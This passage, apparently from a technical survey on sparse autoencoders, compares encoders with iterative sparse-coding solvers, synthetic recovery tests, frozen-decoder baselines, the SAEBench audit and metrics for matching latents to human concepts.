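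The theorem concerns exact recovery of every permitted code and doesn't estimate how many codes an encoder gets wrong or by how much. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution if its weights start close to the true dictionary. The argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

Noise creates a similar limit even for two features. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, consider features that are either on or off and whose directions overlap without being parallel. They prove that no function of a single weighted sum of the neurons can give the exact probability that one of these features is on. In their analogy, wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the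 sprinkler less likely, although the roof is no direct evidence about the sprinkler. This effect is called explaining away, and an encoder that scores every latent separately cannot fully reproduce it.

### Algorithms that solve for the code

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) looks for the code that minimises ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. It starts from z = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the residual r = x − Dz, the part of the activation vector that the current code leaves unexplained.
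2. Change each strength in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the residual: v = z + ηDᵀr.
3. Move every entry of v towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it would cross zero. If strengths must be non-negative, set negative entries to zero as well.

The step size η must be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is 2/3 in the colour example. For the mixture d₁ + d₂ with η = 2/3 and λ = 0.05, the red and green strengths are both 0.3 after one round, then 0.5, 0.63 and 0.72 after the next three, while blue stays at zero. Red and green approach 0.9 instead of their true value of 1 because of shrinkage bias.

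With non-negative strengths, the first round of ISTA is a one-pass encoder with W = ηDᵀ and c = −ηλ. ISTA differs from such an encoder in its later rounds, which compare each direction with the residual instead of the original vector, so what one direction has already explained no longer counts as evidence for another.

FISTA, the fast version of ISTA, takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. After t rounds, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times 1/t². *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of rounds at 100 to 300. A variant called LISTA replaces the fixed matrices with learned ones and needs only 10 to 20 rounds, but it is again an encoder that depends on its training data.

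Matching pursuit builds up the code one direction at a time. It begins with the residual r = x and repeats these steps until it has used a set number of directions:

1. Find the column dⱼ with the largest overlap dⱼ · r.
2. Set the strength zⱼ to this overlap.
3. Subtract zⱼdⱼ from r.

Suppose x = a + 0.8b, where a and b have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. The overlaps with x are 1.4 for a and 1.3 for b, so matching pursuit picks a and gives it a strength of 1.4. It then gives b a strength of 0.6. Both directions are right, but the strength of a is too high and the strength of b is too low. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) refits all the chosen strengths by least squares after each choice and gets the correct strengths, 1 and 0.8. Neither version can remove a direction that it chose by mistake, whereas FISTA can return any strength to zero in a later round.

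*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE whose encoder runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. The design is meant for hierarchical features, where the first steps pick out a broad feature and later steps add detail. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this encoder with TopK, which selects all its latents at once from the original vector. Matching pursuit can recover the right directions even when the dictionary's columns overlap strongly, as long as the overlaps occur within small groups.

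### Learning the dictionary as well

All of these algorithms need a dictionary. K-SVD, published in 2006, is the best-known of the classical methods that alternate between codes and dictionary:

1. Keep D fixed and compute a code for every activation vector, for instance with matching pursuit.
2. For one column dⱼ, take the activation vectors whose codes use it and subtract the contributions of all other columns. The remainders are what dⱼ has to explain.
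3. Replace dⱼ with the direction that fits these remainders best, which is their first left singular vector, and update the strengths to match.
4. Repeat this for every column, then return to the first step.

Until recently, implementations of K-SVD could handle only tens of thousands of samples with hundreds of dimensions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) extended the method to millions of samples and thousands of dimensions in *DB-KSVD*. They compute the overlaps between all columns once per pass and update many columns in parallel, which cuts the running time from weeks to minutes. They also note that, under Gaussian assumptions, a known lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs grows with the square of the number of columns. By this bound, a dictionary ten times as large needs a hundred times as much data.

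### Scoring the recovery of known codes

Researchers can measure errors in the code directly if they generate the data themselves. They choose a dictionary and sparse codes, multiply them to get artificial activation vectors, and test whether a method recovers the codes from the vectors alone. A learned dictionary lists its features in an arbitrary order, so the score has to match them to the true ones first. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

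MCC = (1/N) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|

Here zᵢ is the strength of true feature i across all inputs, and π(i) is the learned latent assigned to it. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. Suppose latent A has correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 with two true features, and latent B has correlations of 0.6 and 0.1 with them. Pairing A with the first feature and B with the second gives correlations of 0.7 and 0.1, which average 0.4. The opposite pairing gives 0.6 twice, so the MCC is 0.6.

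An MCC of 1 means that the codes are correct except for their order, sign, scale and any constant offset. A low MCC can come from errors in the dictionary or the encoder. To tell which, researchers also compute the cosine similarity between learned and true dictionary columns, and the share of active latents that should be active.

### Results on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues tested 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They first supplied the true codes and trained encoders to predict them. An MLP encoder, which has an extra hidden layer, scored about 0.1 higher in MCC than the SAE encoder. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, solving for each code separately gave the best result.

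In the realistic case, where a method must learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the other methods. Optimising the codes on an already trained SAE dictionary gave little benefit, although the same kind of optimisation had performed best with the true dictionary. Sparse coding still performed best, but by a smaller margin, when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language models.

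Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well the methods handle new combinations of familiar features, called compositional generalisation. In their smallest example, three features share two dimensions. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and the test pairs 1 with 3. An SAE mapped the new inputs onto the combinations from training. A larger encoder with an extra layer recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly but got the new one completely wrong. Sparse coding recovered all three combinations. Its codes depend only on the dictionary and the input, so it does not favour features that occurred together in training.

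They then varied the number of dimensions for N = 50 to 200 features with K = 3 to 10 active. FISTA with the true dictionary jumped to near-perfect recovery at about 2K ln(N/K) dimensions, close to the compressed sensing prediction. FISTA with a learned dictionary (DL-FISTA) did so at a somewhat higher number. SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5.

More data did not remove the difference. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

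### Where the error lies

To separate encoder error from dictionary error, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. The scores mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, when they should have risen sharply if the encoder were the main problem. DL-FISTA, which used its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 on the smaller problems. Changing λ helped only modestly. The columns of the SAE dictionaries had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so no solver could recover the true features from them.

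TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 features, it learned a good dictionary, whose columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. Solving for the codes with this dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. Much of TopK's error came from its encoder, since only about half of the latents it activated were the right ones.

Even when the dictionary is bad, the encoder may have caused the problem. Vafaii and colleagues point out that an SAE updates its dictionary during training using the codes its encoder produces, so wrong codes can pull the dictionary's columns in wrong directions. Replacing the encoder after training shows that the dictionary is wrong, but not why.

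The SAEs in these tests were also weak baselines. On the smaller problems, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated about 90% of their latents when only a few features were present, so their codes were hardly sparse. They were trained with a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the penalty in the solver, but a stronger penalty during SAE training might have produced better dictionaries. The plateau at 0.2 to 0.5 is therefore poor evidence of how well a well-tuned SAE can perform.

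Every method that had to learn its dictionary performed poorly when the dictionary was large. With 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's MCC fell to about 0.3, while FISTA with the true dictionary still scored at least 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the main open problem. But they used only 5,000 training examples here, with 10 active features in each, so a typical feature appeared in about five examples. Language-model SAEs train on billions of tokens, and the experiment did not test whether DL-FISTA would recover with far more data.

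### Results on real activations

No one knows the true codes of a language model, so researchers can't compute MCC and compare the methods on other tasks instead. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 activations of GPT-2 Small from 406 million tokens. One used an ordinary SAE encoder, one an MLP encoder, and one an iterative solver called the locally competitive algorithm, which ran for 100 steps per batch. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o describe a latent from its strongest activations, and a second copy used the description to predict where the latent would activate. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of real activations that the second copy predicted.

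| Method | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | 0.061 | 36 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 0.070 | 19 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The count for the solver ignores strengths below 0.00001, since none of its strengths were exactly zero.

Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a powerful one might extract information that the network itself cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this preference is too restrictive, since the activations are already the product of many layers of computation. Their result shows that a richer encoder does not necessarily make latents harder to describe. It does not show whether the network uses the features, and the F1 scores cover only the strongest activations. The solver's score may also be too low, because they had not optimised the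 solver for this scale.

Other comparisons measure how accurately a simple classifier can identify a text's topic, sentiment or language from its codes. On Gemma-2-2B, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.8% for DL-FISTA, 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets. On the smaller Pythia-70M, the three were within 0.2 percentage points. These gains are small, and the tests did not include new combinations of concepts, where solving for the code should help most.

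Valentin and colleagues view SAEs more favourably. Their version of K-SVD performed about as well as SAEs on six measures from SAEBench, a public benchmark, and they take the agreement between such different methods as a sign that SAEs find strong solutions. The agreement supports this conclusion for benchmark performance, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs recover the network's own features, because two dictionaries can be equally useful for these tasks and both differ from those features.

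The largest reported gains come from BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026. It has no encoder and instead refines, over several rounds, the probability that each latent is active. It also adjusts the dictionary updates so that rare features learn about as fast as common ones. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of 524,000 latents matched the Gemma Scope SAEs at detecting concepts with single latents after about 6 million training tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope. BeFOND's scores kept rising with dictionary size, while those of the SAEs largely levelled off. BeFOND needs far fewer tokens, but each one requires several rounds of inference. Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative methods on language models as mixed, so the improvement may come as much from the new way of learning the dictionary as from solving for the codes.

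### Cost and choice of method

By O'Neill and colleagues' formulas, an SAE takes about 4MN operations to encode and reconstruct one input, and an iterative solver takes about as many for each round of optimising the code. For their GPT-2 dictionary, 100 rounds would take about 100 times as many operations as the SAE, and the MLP encoder would take about six times as many as the SAE.

The difference in running time can be much larger, because some solvers make poor use of graphics processors. OMP, for example, must choose latents one after another. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that for an ordinary dense dictionary, the encoder processed about 11,000 times as many inputs per second as OMP. Valentin and colleagues' optimised matching pursuit takes less than a millisecond per activation vector. At one millisecond each, processing a billion tokens one after another would take about 12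 days.

An option that takes less compute is to select the latents in one step and then refit their strengths by least squares. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, such a method chose about 82% of the same latents as the encoder. It lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 but ran 2.6 times slower. But refitting cannot correct a bad selection. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' test with 5,000 features, it made recovery worse because the SAE had activated the wrong latents.

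An SAE encoder is usually the only practical choice for searching billions of tokens or monitoring a model as it runs. An MLP encoder is worth trying when six times the computation is acceptable and the inputs resemble the training data. Solving for each code makes most sense for smaller dictionaries, or when the inputs are likely to combine features in new ways. FISTA is then the better choice if accurate strengths matter, and matching pursuit if the order from broad to specific features matters. With a fixed dictionary and λ, FISTA also normally reaches the same code from any starting point, which is one reason researchers have considered sparse coding as a route to more reproducible features.

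Anyone who has an SAE can test its encoder by running FISTA with the same dictionary on a few thousand activation vectors. If FISTA reconstructs them much better with equally few active latents, the encoder is losing information that the dictionary could represent. If the results are similar, an encoder that uses more compute is unlikely to help much, but the dictionary may still be wrong.

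## Checking a dictionary against baselines and known answers

Researchers check whether the dictionary itself is right in several ways, starting with those that take the least work. They measure how much of the activations the dictionary reconstructs with a given number of active latents, and how much worse the model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the activations. They then train partly random control dictionaries and compare the scores. Finally, they run the same training method on data whose true features they know.

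### Reconstruction at equal sparsity

Explained variance means little without L0, because almost any dictionary reconstructs better when more latents may be active. If one SAE explains 80% of the variance with 40 active latents and another explains 85% with 160, the figures do not show which dictionary is better. Researchers therefore train each design at several sparsity levels and compare explained variance at the same L0.

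SAEs can be compared with simpler decompositions. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) does this for AlphaEarth, the model behind Google's Satellite Embedding dataset. AlphaEarth summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. At equal sparsity, SAEs reconstructed these vectors better than principal component analysis and two other classical methods. This is a weak test, because with 16 components the classical methods use the same 16 for every square, while an SAE with 1,024 latents can choose a different 16 for each one.

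As with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small squared error can hide the loss of a low-variance direction that encodes something important, such as sentiment. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extra training term that rewards reconstructions for keeping information that linear readouts can use. The experimenters chose the term's weight by requiring the readouts' distortion to fall by at least 10% while the squared error stayed within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. However, they refit these readouts to the reconstruction, whereas the model's later layers have fixed weights and may be unable to use the same information.

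### Effect on the model's own loss

To test this, researchers run the remaining layers on the reconstruction and measure how much the next-token loss rises. "Loss recovered" compares this rise with the damage from removing the activations altogether:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_SAE) / (L_removed − L_original)

The result is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it is no better than removing the activations. Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 11.0 with zeros. Then the SAE recovers (11.0 − 3.2) / (11.0 − 3.0) = 97.5% of the loss. If the mean activation replaces the zeros, L_removed might be only 7.0, and the same SAE recovers 3.8 / 4.0 = 95%. Both percentages make the damage look small, even though the 0.2 rise in loss means that the model gives the correct token about 18% less probability (as a geometric mean).

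Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope 2, said in an online discussion that his team kept the version with zeros mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. Using the mean also requires choosing which data to average over. His team planned to publish the losses themselves so that readers could scale them as they wished. He also discussed expressing the damage as an equivalent loss of training compute. He considered this useful but resource-intensive, because it requires the losses of smaller language models.

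The same test works for networks that do not predict text. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), researchers pass the reconstruction through the frozen final part of a physics model, measure the angle by which the output shifts, and compare it with the shift from using the mean activation instead.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, note that inserting SAE reconstructions into a language model still raises its loss significantly, even when the SAE was trained with gradients from that model. They instead keep the SAE fixed and fine-tune the language model. This can make the combination more useful, but a lower loss in the adapted model is not evidence that the dictionary fits the original model better.

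### Random networks and frozen autoencoders

A dictionary can pass both tests without containing the network's own features. One way to judge a good score is to compute the same score in cases where there are few or no features to find.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The latents were about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, and other quality measures were broadly similar. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum thread about such results, one participant relays replies from interpretability researchers who accepted the finding but attributed part of it to the automated scoring. The same participant was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. A random network still passes on information about its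 input, such as the current word, and an SAE can pick that up.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and froze parts of the SAE. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary's columns keep their random starting directions, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. After every training step, the algorithm moves any column that has gone too far back to this limit.
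- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when each latent activates stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. They trained each type at five values of L0 from 80 to 320, then repeated the comparison at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B.

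They compared the SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For interpretability, they again had a language model predict a latent's activations from a written description. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a text's language. The causal editing test, RAVEL, transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target attribute and how well it preserves the others.

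For BatchTopK SAEs with L0 = 160 at layer 12, the results over three training runs were:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with different baselines on different measures. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the SAE, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for sparse probing, against 0.72. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

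Across both models and two SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each setting had only three runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the other 19 comparisons is weak evidence that the scores are equal. The significant differences include a comparison with a frozen-decoder baseline that evidently failed to train, since it explained none of the variance.

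The editing scores from the other two layers add little to the comparison. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail on the target attribute and preserve all the others. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on those layers, so a baseline could nearly match them without changing anything.

### What the baselines show

The columns of the soft-frozen decoder can still learn a great deal. A column that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction can also reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

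Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that the columns cannot align closely with the true features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with a new direction. Under this limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The good probing and editing scores therefore depend little on the looser limit.

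A simpler explanation for the frozen decoder's probing score is that sparse probing, like automated interpretability, uses only the latents' activations. Freezing the decoder can affect these only through the encoder, which is still trained. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder columns of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its activations but received another latent's direction. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86 and automated interpretability at 0.79, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

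Chanin also tested an SAE whose encoder and decoder weights were random, with the same L0. It scored 0.74 on probing with five latents and 0.69 on interpretability. These scores are more informative baselines for the trained SAE than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares SAEs with dictionaries built from labels for the concepts a task requires. In one such task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Shi and colleagues point out that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries when researchers tried to control the model's behaviour on this task by editing only a few latents.

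In the satellite study, 88% of the SAE latents for AlphaEarth matched at most one of 20 groups of mapped concepts, such as water or cropland, while the median raw dimension matched 12. An SAE with a frozen random decoder was similarly selective, so Benson and colleagues attribute the selectivity to sparsity rather than to the learned directions. The 88% is also less impressive because most of the latents matched no group. But the trained SAEs left only an eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen one.

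An earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The later version claims only that current metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and Korznikov and colleagues say their findings are not a verdict against SAEs in general. The experiments support this narrower claim. If a partly random SAE can reach the same score as a trained one, the score is poor evidence that the trained SAE found real features, but it may still have found them.

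### Synthetic activations

Researchers can check directly whether SAEs recover the true features when the data is artificial. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the same number of latents and a target L0 of 20, then compared each true direction with the closest decoder column.

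When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 at a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

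This was a hard test. The compressed sensing formula K ln(N/K) gives about 101 dimensions for these numbers, and in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments even a solver given the true dictionary needed roughly twice that many to recover the codes almost perfectly. The difficulty cannot explain why the three designs failed when all features were equally common, since TopK learned the directions from the same kind of data. It may explain part of the poor recovery when feature frequencies varied.

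Rare features also limit how much a better encoder can help. In *Beyond SAEs*, recomputing the codes with FISTA helped less as dictionaries grew and more features became rare.

Korznikov and colleagues' features also occur independently of one another, unlike features in real text. SynthSAEBench-16k, a public synthetic benchmark, is more realistic in this respect. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 family trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent are active together. A few features are common and most are rare.

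On this benchmark with 20 active latents, Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between the true features and their closest TopK columns. The other designs averaged 0.31 to 0.44, although they explained 77–84% of the variance. Chanin trained SAEs with the benchmark's recommended settings and measured average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79. He used a different matching rule, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the low ones may not be inherent to the designs.

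A ranking on synthetic data may not hold for a language model. TopK had a large advantage on synthetic data, but on Gemma-2-2B its frozen baselines were again competitive with the fully trained version. Synthetic data also assumes that activations are sums of sparse features, so a high score shows that a method works if this is true. A low score is more informative because it shows that the method can fail even under favourable conditions.

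### Board games

Board games provide known answers for checking a dictionary trained on a network that has learned its own representation. Researchers train a small language model on chess or Othello games written as sequences of moves. The rules determine the position after every move, so a program can label each position with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". They then train an SAE on the model's activations and look for latents that match these properties.

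One measure, coverage, takes the best F1 score that any latent achieves for each property and averages these scores over all properties. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 50 positions, and a latent is active in 40 positions, 30 of which have the knight. Then 75% of its activations are correct and it detects 60% of the knights, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

Shi and colleagues report a large gap between trained and control dictionaries on chess coverage. This result is more convincing than a high interpretability score on text because the labels are exact and no language model has to judge the descriptions.

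The rules of chess define the state of the board but not how the network represents it. The network might represent a knight as belonging to the player whose turn it is, instead of as white or black. A latent for "own knight" would then score poorly on "white knight" even if it matched the network's feature perfectly. Researchers can add more properties to the list, but they cannot know when it is complete. Chess also has far fewer kinds of features than natural language, so good coverage there does not guarantee that the same training method finds rare concepts in a large language model.

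### SAEBench and its audit

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues combined eight measures of SAE quality into one public benchmark and released more than 200 SAEs covering seven designs and training methods. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs scored slightly worse on those measures but separated concepts much better, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

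The benchmark includes sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, and tests for absorption and for the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model. Two other measures test whether switching off a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to recognise professions from biased data. If all the doctors in the data are men, for example, the classifier can use gender instead of profession. The test switches off the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy gap between this classifier and an unbiased one disappears.

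Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a separate classifier for each of several professions. It switches off the N latents whose removal most reduces one classifier's accuracy. The score is that reduction minus the average reduction for the other classifiers. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for nurses and by an average of 3 for the other professions, the score is 0.07. N is normally 10 for both measures.

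Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its measures in three ways. He first ran each measure five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by more than about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
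|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, change in target attribute | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The thresholds vary by up to about a factor of two between SAEs, so they are only a rough guide. By this guide, the 0.03 difference in sparse probing scores that Korznikov and colleagues found between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE would be too small to interpret if each had only one score. TPP with 50 latents is so noisy that its smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

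In the second test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k and checked whether the measures ranked them by their similarity to the true dictionary, which he calculated with a version of MCC for directions. He could not include automated interpretability or RAVEL, since artificial features have no meaning in natural language. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 for concepts that combine several features. But when probes used 16 latents, they identified single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every SAE, so the measure could no longer separate SAEs by quality.

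At the normal setting of 10 latents, TPP had a rank correlation of −0.03 with dictionary quality. SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but it ranked a perfect dictionary with perfect codes below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation at this setting also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the synthetic data. With 500 latents, its correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to receive lower scores.

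The third test tracked SAEs during training on Gemma-2-2B. A useful measure should generally rise as an SAE improves and distinguish between SAEs with different settings. With 500 latents, both SCR and TPP fell during training. SCR also fell at the normal setting for two of the four SAEs in one group.

Chanin tested whether the measures could detect small improvements by comparing four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores distinguished differences between the variants from noise with any confidence. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sparse probing on 113 datasets, and one was RAVEL disentanglement. On several others, including SCR with 10 latents, a different variant scored best with each seed. Someone who trained each variant once could easily have reported an improvement that was due to chance.

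Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. The larger version of sparse probing is the most reliable measure he tested, but it ignores the decoder. He attributes its reliability to its many datasets and more careful fitting of the classifiers. RAVEL disentanglement responds to the decoder and has little noise, so it is a sensible complement to sparse probing, although nobody has checked it against known features in this way. Automated interpretability can reveal large differences but not small ones. Chanin's audit relies on one language model for most of its results and on a synthetic benchmark he helped create, so its case against SCR and TPP is stronger than its support for the measures that passed.

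### What to report about a dictionary

A report on a new dictionary should contain at least the following figures:

- the number of latents, the number still alive, and how many tokens a latent must stay inactive to count as dead
- explained variance at several values of L0, with and without any dominant direction in the activations
- the model's loss with the original activations, the reconstruction, zeros and the mean activation, so that readers can calculate either version of loss recovered
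- sparse probing accuracy on the larger set of datasets and RAVEL disentanglement, both with their spread over several training runs
- the same scores for the three frozen baselines, trained on the same data with the same settings
- the share of latents that return when training starts from another seed
- for a new training method, the share of known features it recovers from synthetic data with both common and rare features

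Korznikov and colleagues advise comparing the dictionary with the baselines separately on each measure instead of giving it one overall pass or fail. For example, if the dictionary explains much more variance than the baselines but does no better at probing, then training improved the reconstruction, but the result gives no evidence that individual latents match concepts better.

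## Measuring how well features match human concepts

A dictionary can do well on all of these checks even if nobody knows what its latents represent. Researchers match latents to human concepts in two ways. They can choose a concept, label inputs that contain it, and look for a latent that fires on the same inputs. They can also choose a latent, read the inputs that activate it, and look for a concept that describes them. The first method needs labelled data, so it only covers concepts that someone has thought of in advance. The second can cover a whole dictionary, but someone still has to check each description.

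### From a concept to a latent

Suppose people have labelled 10,000 tokens, 100 of which belong to French words. A latent fires on 120 tokens, and 80 of these are French. Four measures describe the match:

- Precision is the share of the latent's activations that are correct: 80/120 = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of French tokens on which the latent fires: 80/100 = 0.80.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × 80 / (120 + 100) = 0.73.
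- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the tokens in both sets by the tokens in either: 80 / (120 + 100 − 80) = 0.57.

Accuracy would be misleading here. The latent is wrong on 60 tokens, which makes it 99.4% accurate, but a latent that never fires would reach 99%. F1 and IoU avoid this problem because they exclude tokens that are not French and do not activate the latent. For a given concept, they rank latents in the same order, since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1).

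Precision depends on how common the concept is in the labelled data. This latent fires on 80% of French tokens and about 0.4% of others. In a test set with 100 French tokens and 100 others, it would average less than one false detection, giving a precision of about 0.995. A latent can therefore score high on a balanced dataset even if a third of its detections on ordinary text are false.

All four measures count a latent as on only when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the latent more strongly than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But AUC does not depend on how common the concept is, so it can also be misleadingly high. If the French latent had the same strength whenever it fired, its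 AUC would be 0.90.

Researchers scored single neurons this way before they had SAEs. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, used images in which people had outlined objects, materials and other concepts. It took the regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5% and computed their IoU with the outlined regions. A neuron counted as a detector if its best IoU exceeded 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08, so a detector could match its concept very loosely.

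TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, 2018) represents a concept as a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. To find a direction for "striped", for example, researchers train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random ones. They measure how often a small step in this direction raises the network's score for "zebra" on pictures of zebras.

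A linear classifier of this kind, called a probe, multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Probes are a useful baseline for latents because they show how well a linear readout can do when it is trained on labels. If a probe reaches an F1 of 0.95 and the best latent only 0.73, the layer contains the information but the dictionary has not isolated it. If both reach 0.73, the labels may be noisy, or the layer may not represent the concept clearly.

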